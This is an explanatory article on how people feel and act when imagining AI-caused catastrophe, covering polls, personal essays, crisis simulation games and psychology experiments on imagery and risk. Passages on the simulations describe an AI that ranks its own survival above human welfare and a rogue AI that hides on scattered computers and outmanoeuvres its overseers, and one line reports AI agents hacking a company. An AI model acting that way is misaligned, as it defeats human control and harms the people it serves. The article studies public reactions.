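# Emotional and motivational responses to imagining catastrophe from advanced AI

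## What counts as a response to an imagined AI catastrophe?

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deliberately picture it killing or overpowering humanity, or ask others to picture it, because they think argument alone doesn't move most people. In response, some people feel dread, some raise their estimate of the danger, and others join a campaign or lose sleep. Many feel very little and carry on with their day. Researchers, pollsters and journalists tend to describe all these responses with the same few words ("fear", "worry", "concern"), which makes it easy to mistake a finding about one response for a finding about another.

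### What people fear, and why the fear spread

People who warn about advanced AI describe two main routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which a person, group or government uses a capable system to do deliberate harm, such as designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. The other is loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals that nobody chose and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Either route could end in human extinction or in a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term *existential risk* means a risk of either outcome.

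The fear of extinction is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, so anyone who tries to picture the event has to invent most of it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reported that he called the risk from present models low.

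For years this was a worry of specialists. It reached a wide public in 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer and Coxon's resignation posts spread in September. Many Americans were already angry about data centres and anxious about jobs. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reported alarm in Bible study groups, at family dinners and in group chats. It also called the view that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is compatible with Hubinger's figure, since a person can reject the claim that AI will cause extinction and still believe there is a one in ten chance of it, but headlines often omit this distinction.

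### Arguments, pictures and gut-level belief

Most people can read the sentence "AI could cause human extinction" without picturing anything. *How to emotionally grasp the risks of AI safety*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, has readers picture their own living room and their friends dying in it. *Vividness* is how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a description or mental image is. *Mental simulation* is imagining an event as if living through it, with people, places and sensations. The two usually go together, but a reader can skim a vivid passage without simulating anything, and someone with a strong imagination can build a whole scene from one dry sentence. A researcher who gives people a vivid text therefore still has to find out what they pictured.

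The purpose of such exercises is usually to produce *gut-level belief*, which a person feels and acts on rather than only agrees with. The LessWrong essay links this kind of belief to "System 1", psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, and argues that opinions are easier to change than emotional responses. Its writer had seen people respond to the argument for AI danger with polite interest or jokes, and took both as signs that it had not sunk in. Other people notice in themselves this difference between agreeing and feeling. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I don’t feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety* takes its title from the complaint of someone who says they are intellectually convinced. The post proposes hope as the remedy, including awe at the thought of building something wiser and kinder than people are, which suggests that dread is not the only feeling that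 could motivate someone who already accepts the argument.

The idea of gut-level belief combines feeling and acting, as if feeling led to action. Whether it does is disputed, so a fair test has to measure the two separately.

### Eight outcomes that come apart

The table shows how two invented people, Ruth and Colin, would score on eight outcomes that writers on the subject often treat as the same. Ruth has read a lot about AI and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity. Colin thinks the chance is 2 percent.

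| Outcome | What it is | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion at the moment | What a person feels while picturing or reading about the event | Nothing | Dread |
| Risk perception | How likely and how severe a person judges the danger to be | 10 percent; everyone dies | 2 percent; everyone dies |
| Concern | How much the danger worries a person | Very little | A great deal |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the problems a person thinks about | Well below rent and health care | First, most nights |
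| Policy support | Whether a person favours a law, a pause or some other measure | Supports regulation | Has no settled view |
| Stated intention | What a person says they will do | Says she would sign a petition | Says he will stop reading about AI |
| Actual behaviour | What the person does | Has never looked for a petition | Reads about AI until two in the morning |
| Distress | Emotional suffering that persists or interferes with sleep, work or relationships | None | Has slept badly for weeks |

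Ruth's estimate is five times Colin's, and both expect the same outcome if things go wrong. By her own figures, she has five times as much reason to act as he does, yet she does nothing. A pollster who asked only about the likelihood of extinction would count her as the more alarmed of the two. A therapist would see only Colin, and a member of Congress counting letters would hear from neither of them.

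Some voters in surveys resemble Ruth. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll in which 27 percent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely while 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. The poll question doesn't support the title's "don't care", because each voter could name only two issues. Someone with an overdue heating bill might leave a possible extinction off the list and still worry about it a good deal. AI still ranked well below the economy and living costs after the September alarm, according to a survey reported just before the November 2026 midterm elections in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

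Colin has a real counterpart in the parent who wrote *Feelings about the end of the world*. This parent was less than 99 percent confident that humanity would survive advanced AI, which could still mean a fairly small risk, and could not bear the thought that a young son might not live to adulthood. It helped when a friend said that AI would lengthen the boy's life on average across all the possible outcomes, because it could lengthen it so much if things went well. The parent felt better even though the remark did not lower the chance of disaster, so feelings can change while risk perception stays the same.

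People can also worry about AI without supporting the strictest policies against it. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. These answers may be consistent, since a person can fear a technology, want its promised benefits and settle on caution.

### What each kind of evidence can show

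Testimony, or people's own accounts of their experience, is the best source on how it feels to picture the end of the world. It can also reveal responses that no researcher thought to ask about, such as the parent's relief at a thought about averages. It doesn't show how common a response is, because people who tried a visualisation, felt nothing and forgot about it have little reason to write an essay. Testimony is also weak evidence about causes. The LessWrong essayist finds that picturing disaster raises motivation, and admits to not knowing whether it works for everyone, but someone who chooses to do such an exercise was probably motivated already.

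Polls with a proper sample can estimate how many people in a country hold a view, which testimony does badly, and repeated polls can track change. They mainly measure risk perception, concern, salience and policy support, and their results depend heavily on the wording. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but the measure covered every kind of concern, including concern about jobs, so it isn't a count of people who fear extinction. YouGov (2026) came closer to measuring emotion by offering respondents a list of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and more chose "cautious" than "concerned". Even so, ticking "concerned" sums up an attitude and doesn't record how someone's body responds when they picture their friends dying.

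Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. In 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, after asking them whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in some AI development. Thinking about powerful AI first may have led some respondents to report more concern. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked each respondent separate questions about worry, the chance of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, a pause on some AI research, and regulation. This design is better than most for telling these responses apart, because an analyst can look for people who score high on one answer and low on another.

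An ordinary poll cannot establish why opinion changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among American liberals had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Frightening warnings might explain the rise among liberals, but so might distrust of the president, who opposes slowing AI down, or of the companies that build it.

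Randomised experiments can test whether reading about an AI catastrophe changes how people respond. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a vivid account of a catastrophe, a dry account of the same risk, or something unrelated, and then compares the groups. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything except what they read, so a later difference between them is very likely due to the reading. Comparing the vivid and dry accounts isolates the effect of vividness, while comparing the vivid account with the unrelated text measures the combined effect of the warning and its vividness. Such experiments can test effects on any of the eight outcomes, but most cover only those that are easiest to measure. Participants fill in a form a few minutes after reading, so the researcher learns about their emotions, risk perception and stated intentions, but little about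 what they do the following month. Averages can also hide differences between people. If half the participants become more willing to act and half become less willing, the average may not change at all. Ethics rules also prevent researchers from frightening participants as badly as some frighten themselves at home.

Clinicians are the closest observers of lasting distress. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) quotes Jenny and Justin Matthews, two therapists who treat anxiety and who both say that more of their clients are anxious about AI. They say reasonable concern becomes a problem when worry takes over daily life, and that a person with *anticipatory anxiety*, worry about something that has yet to happen, is no longer present with friends and family. Clinicians can observe this in a way that pollsters cannot, but they have no comparison group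 and see only people who come for help. The anxiety also often has mixed causes. Justin Matthews attributed much of it to uncertainty about jobs, so a rise in AI-anxious clients is weak evidence about the effects of imagining extinction.

Some reports combine testimony with clinical opinion. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* is a dialogue between Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety. Because Ivanov's clients have already chosen to work on the danger, he is well placed to describe what the fear does to them but has little basis for estimating how many other people it drove away.

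Some responses appear in records of behaviour. In the week of Coxon's warning, page views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, as the Hindustan Times reported, and a small research group received several unexpected donations. Such records show what people did rather than what they told a survey they would do, but they seldom reveal who acted or why. A page view may come from a frightened reader or an idly curious one, and a donor may have given because of fear, the news coverage, or a friend's request.

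### Two rival expectations

Many who warn the public expect vivid imagining to motivate people. They think a concrete scene, unlike a probability, sets off the feelings that normally make people deal with a threat. The rival expectation is that vivid imagining overwhelms and repels people. Someone who feels a danger too large to deal with may joke, change the subject, decide that the danger is far-fetched, or go on feeling it with no outlet, as Colin does. *How to emotionally grasp the risks of AI safety* contains support for both expectations. It recommends the exercise as a source of motivation, but tells readers who are not ready for it to skip it. It also describes the person who has fully taken in the argument as a deer in the headlights, with no idea what to do next.

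Those who think imagining a catastrophe motivates people and those who think it overwhelms them both expect strong emotion at the moment of imagining. Evidence that a scene frightened people is the easiest to collect, but it does not distinguish the two views, which differ on what happens in the following weeks. If imagining motivates, people who pictured the catastrophe should later rank the issue higher and do more about it than people who read a dry account. If it overwhelms, they should avoid the subject, play down the risk or sleep worse. The emotion might also fade within a day or two without lasting effects, and then neither prediction would hold.

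The answer may depend on what else the person believes. Psychologists use the term *fear appeal* for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, and *perceived efficacy* for the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night and taking his job. He also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*. But he said there was nothing he could do to control it.

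## How do people try to make the danger feel real?

Ron Theusch's mental images of driverless trucks and killer robots came from his work and from a film. Some people deliberately imagine such scenes, either alone with their eyes closed or in a group that role-plays a crisis around a table. Most information about these exercises comes from people who designed them or chose to take part.

### Friends collapsing at a party

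The LessWrong essay on grasping AI risk emotionally contains full instructions for imagining a catastrophe. Readers close their eyes and picture their usual spot at home, including the lights, the sun coming through the windows and the soft sofa. They imagine hosting a drinks party and greeting each friend by name. In the scene, a chemical then activates a virus that everyone already carries. Readers picture their friends collapsing one by one, hear each of them say their last words, and add any detail that makes the scene more plausible. The essay borrows this cause of death from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone.

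The essayist had spent a fair amount of time trying to convince people of the danger, and kept meeting the same three reactions. Some people were stunned and struggled to fit the news into their picture of the world. Others called it an interesting thought and said they would consider it further. The rest joked, for instance that they had never cared much about the world anyway. The essayist thinks only the stunned reaction is appropriate for someone who has fully absorbed and believed the argument. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

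1. Someone who truly believed that AI may kill everyone would be shaken, and would start rebuilding their view of the world around that belief.
2. Most listeners are not shaken, so they have not truly taken the argument in, even if they agree with it.
3. Argument changes opinions more easily than feelings, which depend mostly on intuitive thinking.
4. A detailed scene with familiar people in it does influence intuitive thinking.
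5. Once people feel the stakes, their feelings and opinions pull in the same direction, and they become more motivated to work on the problem.

The only evidence for the last step is the essayist's own experience that visualising disaster helps them stay committed and raises their motivation. They also say that their mind struggles to escape the image, that the exercise hurts, and that anyone who wants to stay emotionally sane may do best to skip it. Although they advocate the exercise, they say they do it half-heartedly, and the essay includes no report from anyone who has done it fully.

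Nothing in the scene involves AI, so a reader could use the same party to take nerve gas or a pandemic more seriously. It conveys how terrible it would be to lose one's friends, which hardly anyone doubted, but leaves out the disputed part of the argument, which is whether and how AI would kill them. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum sympathised with the cause but could not picture what an AI catastrophe would look like, so they asked other members for stories of about 500 words explaining what the AI was for, how its behaviour went wrong, how it physically harmed people and why nobody could stop it. Someone replied that most of the risk probably lies in events that would not make an intelligible story. If so, any scene clear enough to picture is a poor guide to how a catastrophe would happen, though it could still convey how much people stand to lose.

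### Is shock the appropriate reaction?

"Appropriate" can mean that a reaction is normal, that it fits the facts, or that it helps. The essayist says they mean the word normatively, but then explains it by predicting that an ordinary person who cares about the world and processes the argument deeply will probably react with shock.

Testing that prediction requires a way to tell who has absorbed the argument other than by looking for shock. The essayist offers none, so a calm believer always counts as someone who hasn't really taken it in. Behavior would be a better sign. Someone who changes career because of AI risk has acted on the argument, even if they seem cheerful. Jokes are ambiguous, because people often joke about what frightens them. The polite listener may have found the argument weak. The essayist grants that unconvinced people need not feel anything in particular, but an observer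 can't easily tell them from people who agree and feel nothing.

The claim is more plausible if "appropriate" means that the reaction fits the facts. If fear is ever a fitting reaction, it fits a serious chance that everyone one loves will be killed. But how much fear is fitting depends on how likely the danger is, and the exercise leaves out probability. Colin, who puts the risk at 2 percent, would imagine all his friends dying, just as someone who puts it at 50 percent would. Shock is also a reaction to news. A woman who learns that she has a serious illness may be dazed for a week and then start booking appointments, and her calm would not mean that she had stopped believing the diagnosis.

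The essayist's comparison of a shocked person to a deer in the headlights gives little reason to think shock helps, since the deer stands still in the road. The essayist sees this reaction as the start of adapting, but doesn't describe how anyone gets from there to doing something useful. A person who stays stunned may do less about AI than the listener who went away to think about it.

### People who work on the problem without dread

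In an online discussion about how to feel one's beliefs, a researcher who works full-time on AI risk suggested thinking about the consequences often and in detail, and imagining as vividly as possible what they would mean for oneself and others. After a long time working on the neuroscience of motivation, the researcher was fairly sure that this is how people come to feel a belief, but was not sure that anyone should do it for AI risk, and mostly avoided it. The researcher put the chance of doom at roughly 50 percent and really enjoyed not feeling the full weight of it. The researcher thought more terror would probably mean working a little harder for a while, with a real chance of burning out afterwards. The researcher recommended picturing success in the same detail, but admitted that this might not work as well.

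This counts against the idea that shock shows who believes in the danger. The researcher's estimate is five times Ruth's, and the researcher, unlike Ruth, spends every working day on the problem. The remark about burnout is weaker evidence, because it is a prediction about a state of mind the researcher has avoided, and someone who prefers not to feel afraid has a motive to think that fear would do little good. The researcher and the essayist still agree that vivid imagining produces feeling and that the feeling can spur work, at least briefly. Both limit how much of this imagining they do.

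A staff member at Nonlinear, an organisation that works on AI safety, wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post about lacking emotional motivation. The author finds the work highly motivating and attributes this mainly to the scale of what it could achieve. They had wanted to save the world as a child, but later worked on global health, where even an astonishingly successful career might have cut infant deaths in a single country by a percent or two. At another time they were most drawn to animal welfare, but the thought of so much intense pain was crushing, and they knew that most of it would remain whatever they achieved. AI safety revived the childhood ambition because a superintelligent system with good values might end poverty, war and disease together. The author also stopped feeling guilty about neglected causes, since success with AI would help with those too.

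The author does mention that a badly designed AI could kill them and everyone they care about, which is the outcome the party exercise makes readers watch. They include it as one of several practical reasons to work on AI safety, since the work protects the people who do it as well as strangers. The author found an enormous problem crushing when they could make only a small difference to it, and exciting when they thought they might help solve it. This suggests that whether people think they can help matters more than how terrible the imagined outcome is, though one person's career can't establish that.

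One reader thought it suspiciously convenient that a single cause served all of the author's goals. Another replied that the post was about motivation, and was not meant to prove that AI safety deserves priority over other causes. This defence is reasonable and would also apply to the party exercise, as long as nobody treats the strength of the resulting feeling as evidence that the danger is real.

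### Playing through a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, players act as political leaders, companies or even an AI system, and a facilitator works out what follows from their decisions. Unlike the reader who imagines the party and can only watch, a player has to make choices and may cause the disaster.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon exercise with about a dozen people. It followed AI 2027, a forecast in which AI that helps to build its successors becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Participants played roles such as the US president and his chief of staff, and a single person represented everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was bad for humanity because the AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for people if the two conflicted.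 Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his.

His title is a claim about how he thinks, and he doesn't describe being frightened. He probably wasn't a sceptic beforehand, since he counts himself among the many researchers who believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He writes cheerfully, calling himself lucky to have drawn the part and joking about the dice. The jokes could mean that the danger had not sunk in, as the LessWrong essayist's standard would suggest, but it is at least as likely that tone is a poor guide to belief. His role may also have mattered, because he spent the afternoon working out how the AI could succeed, which is very different from picturing friends dying.

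Well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials attended another exercise based on AI 2027, this one in Washington, and the players lost. When the AI turned openly against people, the players had its servers unplugged around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. A participant writes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that the players largely agreed at the end that this system would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The forecast set the pace of events in the exercise, so a player could agree with that conclusion without changing their estimate of the real danger.

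The most detailed accounts of feelings come from one session of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. The United States had led the other players, including China, to agree to stop most research that makes AI more capable. Later the US team secretly agreed to ignore research into cyber weapons by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet went much further and pursued human-level AI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. One of the two people playing the United States found it unnerving how easily the pair had given up on cooperation. They'd had about two minutes to stop Alphabet and had spent them agonizing. The player wrote that only the game had given them a gut sense of how that sort of mistake could destroy everyone.

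Other people in the same session reacted differently. The person playing China wrote mainly about tactics, including how a government can gain an advantage by hiding its intentions behind token gestures of goodwill. Alphabet's player was shocked, but mostly by how quickly China attacked. The facilitator called it the most entertaining session since the game had moved online. Only the US player's response resembles what the LessWrong essayist hopes to produce, and that player wrote mostly about guilt over a decision and little about the horror of the outcome. The players wrote their accounts within days, too early to know whether their reactions lasted.

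### What researchers recorded in 43 games

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge developed the game Intelligence Rising with researchers from other universities. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, one aim is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students of AI governance. Radically transformative AI would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. Teams play governments and technology companies in a game that usually lasts about four hours. Each round covers two years, and in it every team chooses its policies and which AI research to fund, publicly or secretly. If a team deploys the most powerful AI, a dice roll typically determines the ending.

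*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its data are the recollections of three of its authors, who ran the games and had helped design them. They had filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, noting who had played, what had happened, and how prominent certain themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. For the paper, each of them listed lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns of play, and changes in their own views, and together they sorted these answers into groups. The paper reports no measurement of players' emotions and no record of what players did afterwards.

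The facilitators had the impression that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, and that playing often conveys the size and speed of AI-driven change better than abstract discussion does. They caution that this rests on contact with players during the games and immediately afterwards. They also had no comparison group that spent four hours in abstract discussion. The game's design makes any change in belief harder to interpret, because the designers set AI progress faster than they themselves expected so that players would conclude that it might outrun their expectations. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had foreseen, so players who changed their minds may have moved closer to the truth, even though they were responding partly to a pace the designers had chosen to persuade them.

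In almost all the games, the facilitator told the team about to deploy the most powerful AI that it could wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about those concerns beforehand and at least one team championed safety in almost every game. Some groups agreed to pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented disaster. A game rewards winning and losing has no real consequences, so the refusal to wait is weak evidence about what the same people would do in a real company. But it does show that players can spend hours on a possible catastrophe, discuss it seriously and still deploy the AI when a rival is close behind.

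The three facilitators had each run between 15 and 20 games, which gave them more practice at imagining this future than almost anyone. They report that they are considerably more concerned about a military conflict over AI, that the uncertainty feels more visceral, and that they swing between pessimism and optimism. Yet they were still emotionally unprepared for the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, even though their game had included a boom in popular AI products. They say deliberate reasoning let them revise their expectations and redirect their work.

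Better data on players may exist. CSER says that players complete surveys before and after the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews, but neither gives any results. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises about a crisis following the arrival of human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists what participants wanted ready in advance, including sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan, which is evidence about policy support. For a climate simulation, researchers surveyed 949 decision-makers before and after they took part, but UMass Lowell reported that only about 32 percent completed both surveys. People who found the session dull or upsetting could easily be among those who didn't.

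### Who is missing from these accounts

People who play such games usually have some connection with AI already. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of the players worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, told players they were invited because of their "unique background" in developing or regulating AI. *Rehearsing the Future*, an account of similar exercises, describes a room of people from different professions who all felt uneasy about AI from the start. Public events attract a similar crowd. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70 percent for existential risk from unimpeded AI development. The estimate was probably so high in large part because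 of who chose to come.

Even a few accounts from such people can disprove a sweeping claim. The full-time researcher and the Nonlinear staff member both work on AI risk without much dread, so dread isn't necessary for it. The essayist finds that the party scene helps, so picturing catastrophe doesn't discourage everyone. But the essayist doesn't record hours worked or money donated before and after taking up the exercise, and may have been motivated already.

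The advice to skip the exercise is sensible and kind, but it also makes harm harder to detect. If readers follow it, those most likely to suffer never try the exercise and so never report any harm. A hundred grateful readers would then show only that the exercise suits people who felt ready for it. That would tell little to a campaigner who plans to read the scene aloud to strangers, who have had no chance to decide whether they are ready.

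## How does picturing an event change feelings and beliefs?

A stranger who hears the party scene read aloud may become frightened, more convinced that AI will kill people, or both. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how imagining an event affects feelings and beliefs. They asked people to imagine elections, illnesses and small domestic scares, so applying their results to human extinction takes some guesswork.

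### Events that are easy to picture seem more likely

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election, asking some to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and the others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who pictured a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, although imagining it gave them no new information about either man.

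Carroll explained this by the *availability heuristic*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a few years earlier. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. For example, someone estimating how common divorce is may guess high if they quickly think of several divorced friends. Once people have imagined an event, they can imagine it again more easily, and they mistake that ease for likelihood. A rival explanation was that people find an event more likely after working out what would cause it. Carroll therefore asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

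Carroll compared the two groups only with each other, so picturing Carter's victory may have raised his apparent chances, or picturing Ford's may have lowered them. In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, but they did not predict a better season record. Perhaps people can picture a bowl game but have to work out a season record. If so, someone who has just pictured an AI catastrophe might call it likely and still give the same percentage as before.

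Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to imagine having a disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, imagining the disease made catching it seem more likely than only reading about it did. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, trying to imagine the disease made catching it seem less likely. The availability heuristic can explain both results if people take difficulty picturing an event as a sign that it won't happen.

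An AI catastrophe is hard to picture, even for people who study it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for years, writes that he pictured flames and charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases. For AI he could only come up with tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He once asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to picture AI killing people, and the answer was "whirling knives". If the disease result also applies to AI, a campaigner who tells sceptical strangers to imagine an AI catastrophe without helping them picture it could leave them less worried than before. The party scene avoids this problem because a virus does the killing.

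Sherman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that measured behaviour, which few experiments on imagining do. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they got the chance. But they had pictured something pleasant that they could get just by accepting an offer, whereas someone who has pictured human extinction has no similarly simple way to prevent it.

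### Pictures cause more anxiety than words

A frightening text can affect people through its content or through the images they form while reading it. Holmes and Mathews (2005), in *Mental Imagery and Emotion*, separated the two by giving everyone the same descriptions of unpleasant events and asking one group to imagine each event and the other to think about the meaning of the words. The imagery group reported more anxiety. They also rated new descriptions as more emotional, perhaps because they kept picturing events after the exercise ended.

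Holmes and Mathews then repeated the comparison with four groups, two of which heard harmless descriptions. Picturing unpleasant events again raised anxiety more than thinking about them in words, but picturing harmless ones made no clear difference. This time the participants spent ten minutes on an unrelated task before rating the new descriptions, and the groups' ratings no longer differed.

Picturing an event can strengthen pleasant feelings too. *Positive Interpretation Training* (Holmes, Mathews and colleagues, 2006) had 26 volunteers listen to 100 short scenes that ended well. In one, the listener dozes off in front of the television, wakes up thinking there was a frightening noise, and realises with relief that it was their partner coming home. Half the volunteers imagined the scenes, and the other half concentrated on the words. Those who imagined the scenes had a greater increase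 in positive feeling. They also rated new, ambiguous scenes as more positive, even after listening to classical music for ten minutes. The earlier study had used a verbal filler task instead, which Holmes and colleagues suspected had interrupted people's picturing. The sample was small, but the result lends some support to picturing success with AI in as much detail as disaster.

Holmes and Mathews (2010), in *Mental imagery in emotion and emotional disorders*, give three reasons why images might have this power:

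- Emotional systems in the brain respond to signals from the senses, and images can act on them directly.
- Imagining something uses some of the same processes as perceiving it, so people can react as if the event were really happening.
- Images can bring back memories of emotional episodes from a person's own life.

The third reason makes any strong reaction to the party scene harder to interpret. A woman who pictures her friends collapsing may remember the night her father died. Much of what she feels is then grief for him, which is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

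These experiments show that imagining an event produces more emotion than only reading about it. They provide little evidence about how long the emotion lasts. In the 2006 experiment, the final ratings came about ten minutes after the last scene, whereas campaigners hope for a change that lasts months.

### Feelings respond weakly to probability

People rarely worry in proportion to the odds. Hardly anyone would be 25 times as worried about a 50 percent risk of death as about a 2 percent risk. "Risk as Feelings", a 2001 paper by George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch, proposes that people both estimate a danger and feel something about it. On this account, the feeling depends a good deal on how vividly they picture the outcome, and much less on how likely they think it is. When the feeling and the estimate conflict, people often act on the feeling, as when a nervous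 flyer drives despite knowing that planes are safer than cars.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in the same year that strong feeling makes people less sensitive to differences in probability. Even a slight chance of something dreadful brings a picture of it to mind, and the picture is the same whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent. People therefore care much more about whether there is any risk than about whether it is small or moderate.

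This could be a problem for campaigners who want support for practical measures. Suppose a law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent. That would be an enormous achievement, but a voter who has just pictured everyone dying can picture it just as easily at 5 percent. The voter might prefer a measure that promises to eliminate the danger, even if it has little chance of passing.

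### Feelings respond weakly to numbers of deaths

*Psychic numbing* is the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. A newspaper reader may be upset by the death of one named child in a flood, and no more upset, or even less, to learn that ten thousand people drowned. People feel most strongly about individuals they can picture, and nobody can picture eight billion people. Someone who tries to imagine human extinction may picture only a handful of friends, and respond roughly as they would if only those friends died. Writers on nuclear war also use the term more broadly, for the way people stop feeling anything about a danger they live with.

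Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found evidence that people miss the scale of extinction when they consider it alone. In an experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent among those who got only this question, and 9.5 percent among those who first answered a similar question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million.

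Thinking about the city may have made people notice how much larger the whole world is. Or, having just given a figure for one city, they may have seen that the figure for everyone on Earth should be lower and reduced it only to look consistent, without feeling any differently.

### Why extinction seems little worse than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

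Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested that prediction. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent so that recovery would seem more plausible. They asked 1,251 British adults to rank the three outcomes from best to worst. As expected, most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and those who did then said which of the two differences was greater. Different groups read different versions, and the researchers later repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who agreed with Parfit that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater.

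| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80 or 100 percent of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes 80 or 100 percent of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and a short text reminds readers of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

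In both countries, most people who read the plain version disagreed with Parfit. Every other version raised the share who agreed, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths. Judged by those deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent does most of the harm of one that kills everyone. The zebra and sterility versions arouse less of this feeling, which makes it easier to think about the loss of the species.

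Psychic numbing would be a poor explanation of this result. The answer given by people who disagreed with Parfit fits the number of deaths, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second. They seem to have felt a good deal for the dead and to have given little thought to the future. If so, a scene of friends collapsing draws attention to the deaths, and it is the focus on deaths that makes extinction seem unexceptional. The party would look the same if a fifth of humanity survived in other countries and rebuilt. A campaigner who wants people to see what is special about extinction might do better to describe the centuries that would never happen. The reminder about long-term consequences was a few sentences long and contained no vivid scene, yet in both samples it at least doubled the share who agreed with Parfit.

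Schubert (2019), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, suggests that opinions on this question shift easily partly because most people have hardly thought about it. These shifts don't show that Parfit's answer is right, because that depends on how much the lives of people who don't yet exist should count, and reasonable people disagree about that. The version with the wonderful future describes a world without war or sadness, so it changes the stakes as well as the reader's focus.

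People who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest this judgment may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. They could also learn it from the people they work with after joining the cause.

### Beliefs can change while priorities stay the same

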